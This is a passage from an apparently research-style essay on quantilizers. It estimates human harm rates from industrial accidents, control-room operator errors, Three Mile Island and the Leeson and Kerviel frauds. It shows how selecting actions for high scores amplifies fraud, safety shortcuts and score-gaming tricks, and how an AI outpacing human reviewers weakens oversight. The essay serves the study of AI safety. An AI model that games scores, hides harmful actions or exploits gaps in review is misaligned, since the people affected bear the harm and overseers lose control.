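The estimate of expected harm more than triples from the first row to the last, while the number of accidents rises only from 84 to 85. The Poisson interval for 85 events is 68 to 105, so someone who looked only at the count would think the rate was known to within about a quarter. The last row probably exaggerates Bhopal's share, because few of the other death tolls are likely to include people who died years later.

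The quantilizer's guarantee still holds when the tail is heavy, but the designer has to estimate the expected harm from human behaviour. In a power law with Trujillo's exponent and no upper limit on size, the average is infinite, so a bound of ten times the average is useless. With only 85 accidents the exponent is uncertain, and the true value may be just high enough to make the average finite. There must also be some physical limit on the size of an accident, but the average depends on what that limit is. If no accident could kill more than 10,000 people, the fitted average would be about 175 deaths, and with a limit of a million it would be about 340.

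For some technologies, past accidents suggest a limit to how many people one accident can kill. Burgherr and Hirschberg (2005), in *Comparative Assessment of Natural Gas Accident Risks*, used the Paul Scherrer Institute's database of severe energy accidents, which covers mines, pipelines and transport as well as power plants. For 1969 to 2000, it contains 1,870 accidents that each killed at least five people. They killed 81,258 people, an average of 43 per accident. The paper plots how often accidents killed at least a given number of people, and no natural gas accident killed more than about 100. Western dams and nuclear plants had lower expected death rates than gas, but their worst credible accidents could be very large. A designer who considered only the average would therefore give an AI control of Western dams before gas pipelines, even though the estimate for dams depends far more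 on accidents that have not happened.

When the record is short, researchers can estimate how often large accidents happen from the frequency of smaller ones. Trujillo removed the ten deadliest accidents, fitted the power law to the other 75, and found that the new fit predicted the missing ten very well. Extended to larger accidents, the original fit to all 85 implies an accident with 30,000 or more deaths about once in a thousand years. The quantilizer's bound applies to each size of accident separately, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could cause an accident that large as often as every 100 years, and one with q = 0.01 every ten years. Those responsible for the quantilizer could set a separate limit L for each size and avoid relying on an average that may not exist.

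F. R. Farmer set a precedent for such limits in 1967 with a rule for nuclear sites, and the chemical industry later based its own criteria on it. In simplified form, the rule says that an accident ten times as large must be at least ten times as rare. The real accidents fail this test, by a margin that grows with their size. Yet the risk assessments that companies prepare for individual plants always pass, and Trujillo infers that these assessments leave something out. A designer who took p from such an assessment would probably get too low a figure.

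The power law may not hold in future. JPT's writer thinks another accident as deadly as Bhopal is unlikely, because companies everywhere quickly reduced the amounts of toxic material they store. Trujillo worries more about cities growing around dangerous plants, but agrees that planning rules and better safety practice could make the largest accidents rarer. An AI that copied today's operators would benefit from such improvements only as long as it did not reject them to save money.

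### Catastrophes on a world scale

The same pattern appears in much larger disasters. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, compiled wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters that each killed at least 0.1% of humanity. Among those that lasted less than a decade and killed at least 1%, frequency fell roughly in inverse proportion to the share of people killed. Events that killed at least 1% happened about once in 50 years, and those that killed at least 10% about once in 500 years.

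If the frequency of events is exactly inversely proportional to their size, every tenfold range of size contributes the same expected number of deaths. Events that kill between 10% and all of humanity would then account for as many expected deaths as those that kill between 1% and 10%, although history contains very few of the larger events. If they happened once every 500 years on average, we would expect only about one since 1500.

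Steinhardt acknowledges that recorded catastrophes become more frequent in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. This is true even of famines, which better technology should have made rarer. He suspects that earlier events often went unrecorded. The pattern also fails below 1%. If it held, an event that kills at least 0.1% would occur about every five years, but there is only one every 12 or 13 years in the record. Either smaller disasters are missing from the sources, or the true distribution is not a power law. He suggests a log-normal distribution as an alternative, under which the largest catastrophes would be rarer.

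None of his events was an industrial accident. Even if Bhopal killed 20,000 people, its death toll would have to be about 240 times higher to reach his lower threshold. Wars and famines also result from the decisions of many people over months or years, so these frequencies can't serve as a base harm rate for one operator's actions. The pattern also can't extend to events that kill everyone, because humanity would then die out about once every 5,000 years, and our species is far older than that.

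## Errors by control-room operators

Honest mistakes are far more common than malice. Pilots have deliberately crashed about one airliner per 167 million flights, while licensed nuclear operators in Korean simulator exercises got about one step in 170 wrong. A flight contains many steps, so the gap per step is even wider. Control-room errors seldom end in disaster because most do little harm by themselves, and people or safety systems catch many of the rest. An AI that copied the operators would copy their errors too, but it might not have the same protection.

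The standard measure is the human error probability, the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for that error. If operators are supposed to close a valve 1,000 times and forget three times, the probability is 0.003. The unit of exposure is a single action, which resembles one draw by a quantilizer more closely than a flight or a person-year does.

### How analysts assign error probabilities

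Assessing a plant's risk requires error probabilities for tasks that its operators may never have performed outside training. The usual methods start with a typical probability for that kind of task and adjust it for working conditions.

Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) in Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983). An analyst breaks a job into steps and looks up the probability of error for each. The chance of skipping an item is 1 in 1,000 on a short checklist and 3 in 1,000 on a long one. The chance that a crew has not yet diagnosed a problem falls from 1 in 10 after 10 minutes to 1 in 1,000 after 30.

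In the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which the British ergonomist Jeremy Williams devised in the 1980s, the analyst classifies the task as a whole to get a starting probability of error. These probabilities run from 0.55 for an unfamiliar task done at speed to 0.00002 for obeying a system's command under automated supervision. The analyst then picks the conditions that make errors more likely and judges how strongly each applies. For example, a task done from written procedures with some checking starts at 0.003. Shortage of time multiplies this by 11 at full strength, or by 6 at half strength. If time is short at half strength and poor feedback applies in full, at a factor of 4, the probability of error is 0.003 × 6 × 4 = 0.072.

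SPAR-H, a simpler method for US regulators, has only two base error probabilities, 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. Boring and Blackman explain that the analyst multiplies these by factors for eight conditions, including stress, complexity, training and the quality of the displays.

| Method | Trained operator carries out a written step | Very little time | Extreme stress | Poor displays |
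|---|---|---|---|---|
| THERP | 0.001–0.003 | Diagnosis fails 1 time in 10 after 10 minutes | × 5 | Separate values for each layout |
| HEART | 0.003 | Up to × 11 | Up to × 1.3 | Up to × 4 |
| SPAR-H | 0.001 | × 10 | × 5 | × 10, or × 50 if misleading |

The three methods give roughly the same error probabilities for routine steps but disagree about the effect of conditions that make those steps harder. Stress raises the error probability fivefold in two of the methods and by less than a third in the other. Most of these numbers came from expert judgement, because few measurements existed when they were chosen.

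### What measurements show

Ordinary accident reports are a poor source of error rates because they leave out the occasions when everything went well. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, had this problem with an earlier project, which analysed about one event a month and had covered only about 20 by 2011. Chang and Franklin (2018) explain in *SACADA Data for HEP Estimates* that the project's detailed accounts helped analysts understand how operators behave, but that analysts could not calculate an error probability without a count of successes.

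In *Human error probabilities from operational experience of German nuclear power plants*, Preischl and Hellmich (2013) used event reports to estimate error probabilities for tasks where they could work out how many times staff had performed them. A second part (Preischl and Hellmich, 2016) added another 30 estimates, and GRS, Germany's nuclear safety research organisation, reports more than 100 usable samples from its project. The great advantage of these data is that they come from real plants. But an error that somebody corrects before it has consequences may never appear in an event report, so the method suits only tasks whose errors are hard to miss.

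Simulators avoid this problem because observers can see every step. Korea's HuREX programme reviewed recordings and logs of licensed crews during their regular training. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) lists 131 omissions and 58 wrong actions in 31,962 opportunities for error. That is an average of 5.9 errors per 1,000 opportunities, but the rate varied widely between tasks.

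| Task | Opportunities | Errors | Error probability (5–95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare a reading with a set value | 6,930 | 1 | 0.0002 (0.00003–0.0006) |
| Check an indicator, such as whether a valve is closed | 9,572 | 19 | 0.002 (0.001–0.003) |
| Operate a simple switch or valve | 2,762 | 37 | 0.014 (0.010–0.017) |
| Keep adjusting equipment as conditions change | 556 | 29 | 0.053 (0.038–0.069) |
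| Tell a colleague to operate equipment | 830 | 53 | 0.064 (0.051–0.079) |
| Diagnose a fault | 12 | 0 | 0.038 (0.0002–0.145) |

The figures for telling a colleague to operate equipment come from older control rooms with analogue instruments, and the rest come from fully digital ones. Each probability is calculated with half an error added to the count, so that a task with no recorded errors doesn't get a probability of zero. The last row covers only 12 diagnoses, which can establish little, though errors probably matter most in diagnosis.

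Operators made errors in checking an indicator about as often as the older methods would predict, but their error rate in operating a simple switch was 14 times SPAR-H's base value for an action. Conditions may explain part of the difference, because all of the HuREX exercises in digital control rooms involved a malfunction or an emergency, for which a SPAR-H analyst would use higher multipliers. The reviewers also counted any act that might indirectly reduce safety, including acts that operators later corrected.

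Training staff enter the results in SACADA, the NRC's own simulator database. By March 2018 it held records of 26,153 attempts by crews to meet a training objective, of which 209, or 8 per 1,000, were unsatisfactory. That rate is close to the Korean average, although one SACADA objective can cover several procedural steps. Chang and Franklin warn that analysts must adjust simulator rates before applying them to real events, because stress, crew composition and the standard for success differ.

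*SACADA and HuREX part 2* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2022) used both databases to estimate how often crews would fail at one emergency task. If a reactor loses all the water that normally carries away its heat, operators must pump cold water into the reactor circuit and let hot water out. Three analyses of SACADA data put the chance of failure at 0.019, 0.039 and 0.061, and the HuREX data gave 0.039. Analysts using the same database can differ threefold, partly because they disagree about which steps belong to the task. The lowest estimate also depends on very few errors. One of its three components was based on a single failure in 420 attempts, with a 95% Poisson interval of 0.00006 to 0.013.

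If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chose how to carry out this whole emergency task in a single draw, its chance of failure could be as high as 0.39. With q = 0.01, the upper limit exceeds 1, so the guarantee would not limit the chance of failure. But the emergency is very rare, and failing at the task does not by itself release radioactivity.

### From error to disaster

An event tree shows how an error may lead to a disaster. It branches wherever somebody or something could stop the error, and the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it. If an operator makes a dangerous error on 1 action in 1,000, the crew fails to correct 1 such error in 10, and an automatic barrier fails 1 time in 1,000, then 1 action in 10 million leads to a disaster.

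| Path | Calculation | Probability per action |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Error, which the crew corrects | 0.001 × 0.9 | 0.0009 |
| Error not corrected, but the barrier holds | 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.999 | 0.0001 |
| Error not corrected, and the barrier fails | 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.001 | 0.0000001 |

In the event tree, which uses invented numbers, the operator errs in 1 action in 1,000 and disaster follows 1 action in 10 million. The record of real reactors allows a rough check. There have been two very large releases in about 20,000 reactor-years. Operators' actions helped cause the one at Chernobyl, while a tsunami set off the one at Fukushima. One release in 20,000 reactor-years would match the event tree if operators had about 500 opportunities per reactor each year to make a dangerous error. That number is plausible, but with only one event, the true release rate could be as low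 as a fortieth of 1 in 20,000 reactor-years or nearly six times as high. Many other combinations of error, recovery and barrier failure would also fit the record.

The invented 1 in 10 chance that an error goes uncorrected looks too low. In the digital control rooms that Park and colleagues describe, operators and their coworkers corrected 65 of 251 errors, leaving about three in four uncorrected. They corrected 15 of 27 errors in gathering information, but only 10 of 77 in operating equipment. Crews in analogue rooms corrected 9 of 20 errors in operating equipment. Park and colleagues suggest that digital screens make information easier to find but add work, because operators have to navigate between displays.

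Most of the emergency exercises lasted less than half an hour on average, so later checks, such as those by a new shift or an adviser who watches the main safety readings, might have caught more errors. If a crew misses three errors in four, these checks would have to catch nearly nine in ten of the missed errors to bring the overall share missed down to 1 in 10.

Operators sometimes take harmful actions that no procedure calls for. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Evidence of Minimum Human Error Probability for a Single Emergency Event*, found two such actions in 107 simulated emergencies. In one, an operator improperly stopped a pump that was injecting cooling water. In the other, an operator opened a release valve on a damaged steam generator, then noticed the mistake and reversed it. Both operators were qualified but had never run a commercial plant. Two events are too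 few for a firm rate, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 7 per 100 emergencies.

### Why a second checker may add little

A second check, like the two-person rule against sabotage, loses much of its value if the two people's failures are related. In a control room, both people see the same displays and have the same training, and the second may trust that the first was right. THERP accounts for this dependence with five formulas. If k is the chance that the second person fails when working independently, the chance that they fail after the first person has failed is a weighted average of k and 1, with more weight on 1 as dependence grows.

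| Dependence | Second person's chance of failure after the first fails | With k = 0.001 | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.051 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.144 | 1 in 7,000 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.5005 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

Under high dependence, a checker who would fail 1 time in 1,000 alone misses about half of the first person's errors, so adding the checker only halves the risk. Hiring a more careful checker hardly helps, since even one who never failed alone would still miss half of those errors. A checker who works from a different instrument or starts from different assumptions would help much more, because that reduces the dependence.

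Analysts distrust very low error probabilities even when the arithmetic allows them. One step in the NRC's guide to SPAR-H is to apply a minimum value to the final probability. In their study of unprescribed actions, Kim and colleagues cite one argument for setting it at 1 in 100,000, which is that men in their 40s and 50s die of heart failure at a rate of about one per million hours. A calculation that puts an operator's failure far below that has probably left something out. The 1 in a million for two independent checkers would be below this minimum.

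Swain and Guttmann documented no basis for the weights in their formulas and recommended that others revise them when data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for over 40 years. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) is a first attempt to estimate the weights, based on errors by students who started up a simulated reactor. Yang and Park counted how often a student who had failed one action also failed a later one. In eight example pairs of actions, the weight ranged from 20% to 100%, whereas THERP uses 5% for low dependence, 14% for moderate and 50% for high.

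This suggests that dependence is often strong, but the evidence is thin. Each estimate comes from one or two students who failed both actions. All eight pairs had at least one such student, so the sample could not have shown zero dependence. Yang and Park also had the same person perform both actions, whereas a checker is a different person. They found stronger dependence when both actions used the same part of the display, which fits the idea that shared information leads to shared errors. They describe the results as preliminary.

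Dependence between failures can also make the event tree's estimate much too low. If the crew's recovery is highly dependent on the original error, the chance that they miss the error rises from 0.1 to (1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.55, and disasters become 5.5 times as likely. The increase is far greater if the crew can switch the barrier off and the mistaken belief behind the first error gives them a reason to. Applying the same formula to the barrier gives a disaster probability of 0.001 × 0.55 × 0.5005, or about 1 in 3,600 actions instead of 1 in 10 million.

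### Three Mile Island

Operators overrode a barrier at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. At about 4 a.m., the main pumps supplying water to Unit 2's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, as designed. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out because the electrical signal holding the valve open had stopped, but the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

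Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water, but the operators cut back the flow. No instrument directly measured the water level in the reactor, so the operators relied on the level in the pressuriser, a connected tank, which was rising and seemed to show too much water. In training, they had been strongly warned against letting that tank fill up. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, which made it harder to pick out the ones that mattered.

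The operators believed that the faulty relief valve was shut. The leak went on for over two hours, until a shift supervisor who had just arrived, and had not been working under that assumption, suggested closing a second valve behind it. By then it was too late to save the core, and about half of it melted. The containment building kept in most of the radioactivity.

SPAR-H's multipliers show how badly such conditions can affect a competent crew. The method gives a base probability of 0.01 for a diagnosis error, which it multiplies by 5 for extreme stress, 5 for high complexity and 50 for misleading instruments. The product, 12.5, is too large to be a probability, so the method applies a correction that gives about 0.93. Choosing the multipliers after the accident makes the result clearer than any forecast would have been, but an error this likely is hard to describe as a rare lapse by an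 individual.

The commission President Carter appointed to investigate the Three Mile Island accident found that the operators' actions had turned a minor incident into a serious accident. It also blamed their training, unclear procedures, the design of the control room, and a failure to learn from earlier incidents. In September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at the similar Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had warned about what might happen if the same events occurred again, but the warning never reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

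Writers on safety often attribute 60% to 90% of accidents to human error. The share depends on how far back investigators trace the causes. If they had looked only at the crew's actions at Three Mile Island, they would have classified the accident as operator error. But a misleading light caused the crew's mistake, and the engineers who chose the light and the managers who did not pass on a warning had also made errors, outside the control room. A designer who wants a harm rate for an AI operator should therefore ask whose decisions the AI will take over. Replacing the crew with an AI leaves the misleading light in place, and an AI trained on the crew's responses to it could make the same mistake.

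### Without the human barriers

Operators, like pilots and saboteurs, cause few disasters partly because of safeguards that an AI might lack. The event tree shows how much each safeguard matters. Suppose an AI takes 100,000 actions a year of the kind in the event tree, and the authorities will accept one disaster in ten years.

| What still stands between an error and a disaster | Disasters per action | Expected disasters a year if the AI imitates people (q = 1) | Smallest permissible q |
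|---|---|---|---|
| Human recovery and the barrier | 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| The barrier only | 1 in a million | 0.1 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | None |

Removing the crew's checks leaves no room for selection to favour errors, and the barrier must still work as well as before. The last row assumes that every dangerous error leads to disaster if nothing stops it. If only 1 in 100 did, an exact imitation of the operators would still cause one disaster a year, ten times the limit. The table also assumes that selection could favour these errors, which depends on how they score.

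Simulator reviewers label each honest error, so designers can remove the bad steps from the training data, an advantage they lack with spies. But an AI that never sees an operator notice and correct an error will have no example to follow when it makes a mistake or takes over from a person who has made one. Reviewers also recognise errors by comparing the crew's actions with the procedures, so they may overlook cases where the procedure was wrong.

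Human checks also need time. Kim and colleagues estimated how the chance of an uncorrected harmful action changes with the time left to correct it, using THERP's dependence formulas for most of the recovery steps. They assumed that no action would be corrected with less than five minutes left, which gave a rate of 4.4 uncorrected harmful actions per 10,000 minutes of work. With between 30 minutes and 8 hours left, the rate was a fortieth of that. In many plants, an adviser checks the main safety readings every 15 minutes after a reactor shuts down. An AI that takes one action a second would take 900 actions between two of those checks, and might base many later actions on an early mistake.

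A similar problem arises when an AI takes more actions than a reviewer can check. If an AI takes 20,000 actions a day and a reviewer can examine only 200, even a reviewer who never makes a mistake would miss 99% of the AI's errors, unless something else picked out the actions that needed attention.

People may also watch less carefully when a machine does the work. Park and colleagues compared manual and automatic control of the rods that regulate a simulated reactor's power. Automatic control reduced the number of steps, but students made more errors with it. Many stopped monitoring the core temperature while the machine raised the power, though the procedure required them to keep it below 399°C. The effect was weak and barely met a loose statistical standard, and licensed operators showed no clear sign of it. If the effect holds for people who supervise an AI after years without running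 the plant, they will miss more errors than today's crews do.

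## Traders and managers who committed fraud

A quantilizer can make a harmful action up to 1/q times as likely as it is among people, but this worst case occurs only if the action scores well. An operator usually gains nothing by misreading a dial, whereas fraud often raises the score, since its purpose may be to improve the results by which employers judge people. Two traders who caused enormous losses at their banks had looked unusually profitable until shortly before the losses were discovered.

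### Nick Leeson's false profits

Nick Leeson ran the Singapore futures business of Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old. His job was arbitrage, buying a contract on one exchange and selling the same contract on another at a slightly higher price. Barings' managers thought this carried little risk because the two positions cancel out. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), which summarises the official inquiry, Leeson also made unauthorised bets for two and a half years. By early 1995, these bets would pay off only if Japanese share prices rose without large swings and Japanese bond prices fell.

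Barings' draft accounts for 1994 showed a pre-tax profit of £102 million, but left out £185 million that Leeson had lost that year. With those losses included, the group would have shown a loss of £83 million. He hid his losses in a secret account numbered 88888, and his superiors believed he was one of the bank's star traders, according to The Independent. He was due a bonus of £450,000. At one point Barings' managers acknowledged that his supposed arbitrage produced over 60% of their worldwide derivatives revenue.

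At the end of 1994, the hidden losses were just over £200 million and the group had about £350 million of capital, so it might have survived if someone had found the losses then. Japanese share prices began to fall in mid-January. By 27 February the losses had reached £827 million, and closing the remaining positions brought them to £927 million, with a quarter of the total lost in a single day.

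Leeson could hide all this because he managed both the traders and the back office, the staff who record and settle trades. An internal audit pointed out many of the weaknesses in August 1994, but managers acted on it too slowly or not at all, and kept sending money to Singapore. Hansard (1995), the record of the British Parliament, notes that Barings was apparently lending clients more than £300 million for trades against collateral of about £31 million.

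The inquiry concluded that managers should have been suspicious of such high profits from a supposedly riskless business. The same figures would have put Leeson near the top of a quantilizer's ranking of traders by reported profit.

### Jérôme Kerviel's hidden gamble

Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, was supposed to deal in a type of option and cover the risk. *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's own inspectors, describes how he instead bet on falls in share indices, mainly the German DAX. His bets reached €28 billion at the end of June 2007. He closed them, then built up new ones that reached €30 billion at the end of October. By the end of the year he had made €1.5 billion, nearly all of which he concealed. In the first 18 days of January 2008 he bet €49 billion on a rise. The bank discovered the position and sold it over three days at a loss of €6.4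 billion, or €4.9 billion after deducting his earlier gains.

The inspectors found 947 fictitious trades that made his real bets appear covered, and 115 pairs of fictitious trades that disguised his profits. He cancelled these trades before anyone was due to confirm them, and forged seven emails to support his explanations. His desk's manager checked its net position against a risk limit of €125 million, but the fictitious trades offset the real ones, so the position looked acceptable.

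Some of the hidden gains improved Kerviel's official results. He declared earnings of €43 million for 2007, including €25 million from trading on the bank's own account. His legitimate business could explain only about €3 million of that €25 million. The inspectors calculated that he accounted for 59% of his desk's earnings, although the head of the desk managed seven people. International Business Times' *SocGen controls lacked depth* reports that he got a bonus of €60,000 for 2006 and half of the €600,000 he asked for the following year.

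Kerviel's desk had no manager for two and a half months in early 2007, just as his bets became very large, and the next manager had no experience of the job. The Eurex exchange wrote to the bank twice about his trading. According to *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*, his trades set off 93 alerts, and staff accepted his explanations too readily. The inspectors judged that staff had mostly followed their procedures, but that the procedures did not require anyone to check cancelled trades or the full size of positions.

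The bank had an interest in presenting the fraud as the work of one man. Mediapart reports that Kerviel insisted from the start that his superiors knew about his excesses, while they denied it. The inspectors found no evidence that his superiors knew about the fraud, but found signs that an assistant had helped him.

Better accounting would have exposed Leeson's losses at the end of 1994, but it would have made Kerviel look even better at the end of 2007, when his true profit was over 30 times what he declared. Scoring traders by profit ignores the risk they took to earn it. If a ruinous gamble pays off in nine years out of ten, 90% of the people who take it will look successful in any one year, even if they report every figure accurately.

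### How common corporate fraud is

Two cases can't give a harm rate without a count of traders, but there is better evidence on companies. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimate in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* that 10% of large US public companies are committing securities fraud in an average year (95% interval: 7% to 14%). They define securities fraud mainly as misleading investors about something important, and estimate that only a third of frauds are ever detected.

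Dyck and colleagues base their method on the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited about a fifth of large US public companies. After fraud at its client Enron became public in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for anything wrong. Investors who bet on falling share prices also examined these companies closely, as did journalists. The researchers looked only at frauds that had begun before the scandal, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred them.

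Dyck and colleagues estimated how much fraud is detected by comparing Andersen's former clients, which received extra scrutiny, with other companies. The method assumes that this scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former clients, and that those companies had been no more dishonest than others. In an invented example, investigators find fraud at 9% of the former clients and 3% of other companies, so they must have missed two-thirds of the frauds at the others. Using four measures of misconduct, Dyck and colleagues found detection rates from 29% to 52%, and their best estimate was 33%, with a 95% interval of 24% to 45%. Dividing the rate of known fraud by the detection rate gives the true rate, as it does for spies.

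Andersen's clients looked no worse than other auditors' clients on eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting from 1998 to 2000, which supports the assumption that they were no more dishonest. If the extra scrutiny missed some frauds, the true rate is above 10%. It could also be below 10%, because lawyers and auditors may have been quicker to allege fraud at a former Andersen client than at another company that had done the same thing. The companies settled these allegations out of court, so nobody proved intent.

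A fraud rate of 10% a year is very high for a quantilizer that draws on how people run whole companies. With q = 0.1, the upper limit is 100%, so the guarantee would allow fraud at every company every year. Most of these frauds are not catastrophes, however. Dyck and colleagues put the average cost at 16% of a company's share value. Averaged across all companies, fraudulent or not, the loss is 1.6% a year, which a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could raise to as much as 16%.

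The rate per person is lower than the rate per company. If each large company has 20 managers who could falsify its accounts, and only one does so at each fraudulent company, the rate is 1 in 200 manager-years.

*Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey of fraud investigators by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, analyses 2,402 cases in which people defrauded their own employers. Each respondent described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The survey can't give a rate of fraud per employee, because it leaves out employees who did nothing wrong and frauds that nobody found. It also favours large cases. Its widely quoted figure that organisations lose 5% of revenue to fraud is the respondents' own estimate.

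ACFE's data are more useful on the size and duration of fraud. The median loss was $104,000 and the average was $1,457,000, even though the analysts capped the largest losses. So a few big cases account for much of the harm, as with industrial accidents. A typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

### When the worst case is reached

How much a quantilizer increases fraud depends on how fraud relates to reported profit. Suppose that 0.05% of trader-years are fraudulent (an invented figure) and that a quantilizer keeps the top 1% by reported profit. Out of a million trader-years, 500 are fraudulent and the quantilizer keeps 10,000.

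| Where the frauds rank by reported profit | Frauds among the 10,000 kept | Share of those kept | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the top 1% | 500 | 5% | 100 |
| Half in the top 1% | 250 | 2.5% | 50 |
| Spread evenly, because fraud is unrelated to profit | 5 | 0.05% | 1 |
| All below the top 1%, because fraud lowers profit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a quantilizer keeps a fraction q of actions, and a share s of the harmful actions falls within that fraction, harm becomes s/q times as likely. The guarantee assumes the worst case, s = 1.

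Fraud can be dangerous even if fraudulent traders don't dominate the rankings. Suppose reported profits follow a normal distribution and fraud raises or lowers a trader's reported profit by a fixed number of standard deviations. The next table gives the approximate amplification.

| Effect of fraud on reported profit | Amplification at q = 0.1 | Amplification at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers it by 1 standard deviation | 0.1 | 0.04 |
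| None | 1 | 1 |
| Raises it by 1 standard deviation | 3.9 | 9 |
| Raises it by 2 | 7.6 | 37 |
| Raises it by 3 | 9.6 | 75 |

If fraud raised traders' profits by one standard deviation, most fraudulent traders would still fall outside the top 1%, but fraud would be nine times as common in the top 1% as among traders overall. Selecting more strictly for profit makes fraud more common among the traders chosen if fraud raises profit, and less common if fraud lowers it.

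Designers could wait before scoring anyone, so that some frauds are discovered first, but this would have a limited effect. Suppose that only a third of traders' frauds are ever detected, as Dyck and colleagues estimate for companies, and that half of those take more than a year to find, as in the ACFE survey. Waiting a year would then expose about a sixth of all frauds, which would lower the worst-case amplification from 100 to about 83. Waiting until every detectable fraud had been found would lower it only to about 67.

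### Which harms score well

The table sorts other kinds of harm in the same way and gives the likely pattern for each when the score is profit or output. The amplifications are judgements, not measurements.

| Harm | Likely effect on the score | Likely amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Open sabotage, such as a deliberate air crash | Lowers it sharply | Close to 0 |
| Spying | Little, or raises it if the spy works hard to gain access | 1 or somewhat more |
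| Blunders | Lowers it, or none if the harm comes later | 1 or less |
| Safety shortcuts | Raises it by saving time or money | Up to 1/q |
| Theft from an employer | Lowers it slightly | Slightly below 1 |
| False accounts and hidden gambles | Raises it, often by a lot | Up to 1/q |

Open sabotage scores badly only if the score includes its consequences. If a system scored a plan for running a reactor on the cost of the first hour, it might miss damage that appeared in the second hour.

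Some blunders should also be counted as shortcuts. More than two-thirds of the errors in the Korean simulator exercises were omissions. Leaving out a step usually saves time, so a score that rewarded speed would also reward many of these errors.

Selecting for reported profit can reduce the number of frauds while increasing the total loss. In ACFE's survey, 90% of cases involved theft or misuse of the employer's assets, with a median loss of $100,000. Only 6% involved false financial statements, but their median loss was $1 million. Suppose a group of people commits 90 thefts and 6 accounting frauds, each causing the median loss for its type. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that chose by reported profit might eliminate the thefts and make accounting fraud ten times as common. There would then be 60 frauds instead of 96, but total losses would rise from $15 million to $60 million.

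Designers can assume a factor smaller than 1/q only for harms whose scores they have checked, so they still have to assume the full 1/q for harms nobody has foreseen.

### What Carey's experiments show about selection

Whether selection helps depends just as much on the scores that good behaviour gets. Carey's experiments with a simulated car, a hopping robot and a pinball game are an early example. Carey ranked recorded human runs by their proxy scores and trained a neural network to imitate only the best-scoring fraction q, with five training runs for each of q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01.

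Selection clearly beat plain imitation only for the hopping robot, although the paper's abstract says that quantilizers outperform the alternatives. In the human runs, the robot tended to hop better when it leaned further forward, so choosing the runs with the most lean also chose better runs. This relationship did not hold outside the human range, where the maximiser fell over.

In the pinball game, a player could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table. Carey treated this trick as the hidden harm and subtracted a penalty for it from the true score. This should have been a good test of whether selection amplifies harm, but even the proxy score showed no clear trend as q fell.

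One likely reason is a lack of data. With 380 recorded games, q = 0.01 leaves about four to learn from, compared with nine runs for the car and 38 for the robot. A network trained on four games may play badly whatever those games contain. The 1/q bound does not account for this practical drawback of a small q, which would be just as serious for an occupation with few recorded examples.

### When more selection stops helping

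Best-of-N sampling avoids this shortage because a language model can write as many answers as the designers want. N corresponds to 1/q. Suppose 0.05% of the model's answers are fraudulent and these always score highest. With N = 100, the chance that at least one answer is fraudulent, and that a fraudulent answer is therefore chosen, is 1 − 0.9995^100, or 4.9%. For a quantilizer that keeps the top 1%, the chance of choosing a fraudulent answer is almost the same, at 5%.

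A simple model shows when a larger N starts to do harm. Suppose the true value of honest answers is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores rank these answers correctly. A fraudulent answer scores higher than all of them but has a true value of −50.

| N | Average value of the best honest answer | Chance of picking a fraudulent answer | Expected true value |
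|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05% | −0.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.5% | 1.28 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.0% | 1.35 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.9% | −0.05 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 39% | −17.7 |

The expected true value peaks at an N of about 18. Beyond that point, each extra answer improves the best honest one by less, while the chance of fraud keeps growing almost in proportion to N. By N = 100, the system does slightly worse than picking an answer at random. The average proxy score keeps rising as N grows, so designers who looked only at that score would see steady improvement.

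The best N depends heavily on how common fraud is. If fraud were ten times rarer, at 0.005% of answers, the best N would rise from 18 to about 130. If fraudulent answers were spread evenly through the rankings, the chance of picking one would stay at 0.05% for every N, and raising N would keep improving the results, though by less each time.

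## AI agents trained on human behaviour

The harm rates given so far describe people, but a quantilizer would sample its actions from a model of people. No company can keep thousands of pilots on hand to suggest actions, so designers would train a model to predict what pilots do and sample from its predictions. The human rate applies to the AI only if the model copies people's restraint as faithfully as their skills. Even then, total harm depends on how many copies of the AI are running and how many choices each one makes.

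### A language model as the base distribution

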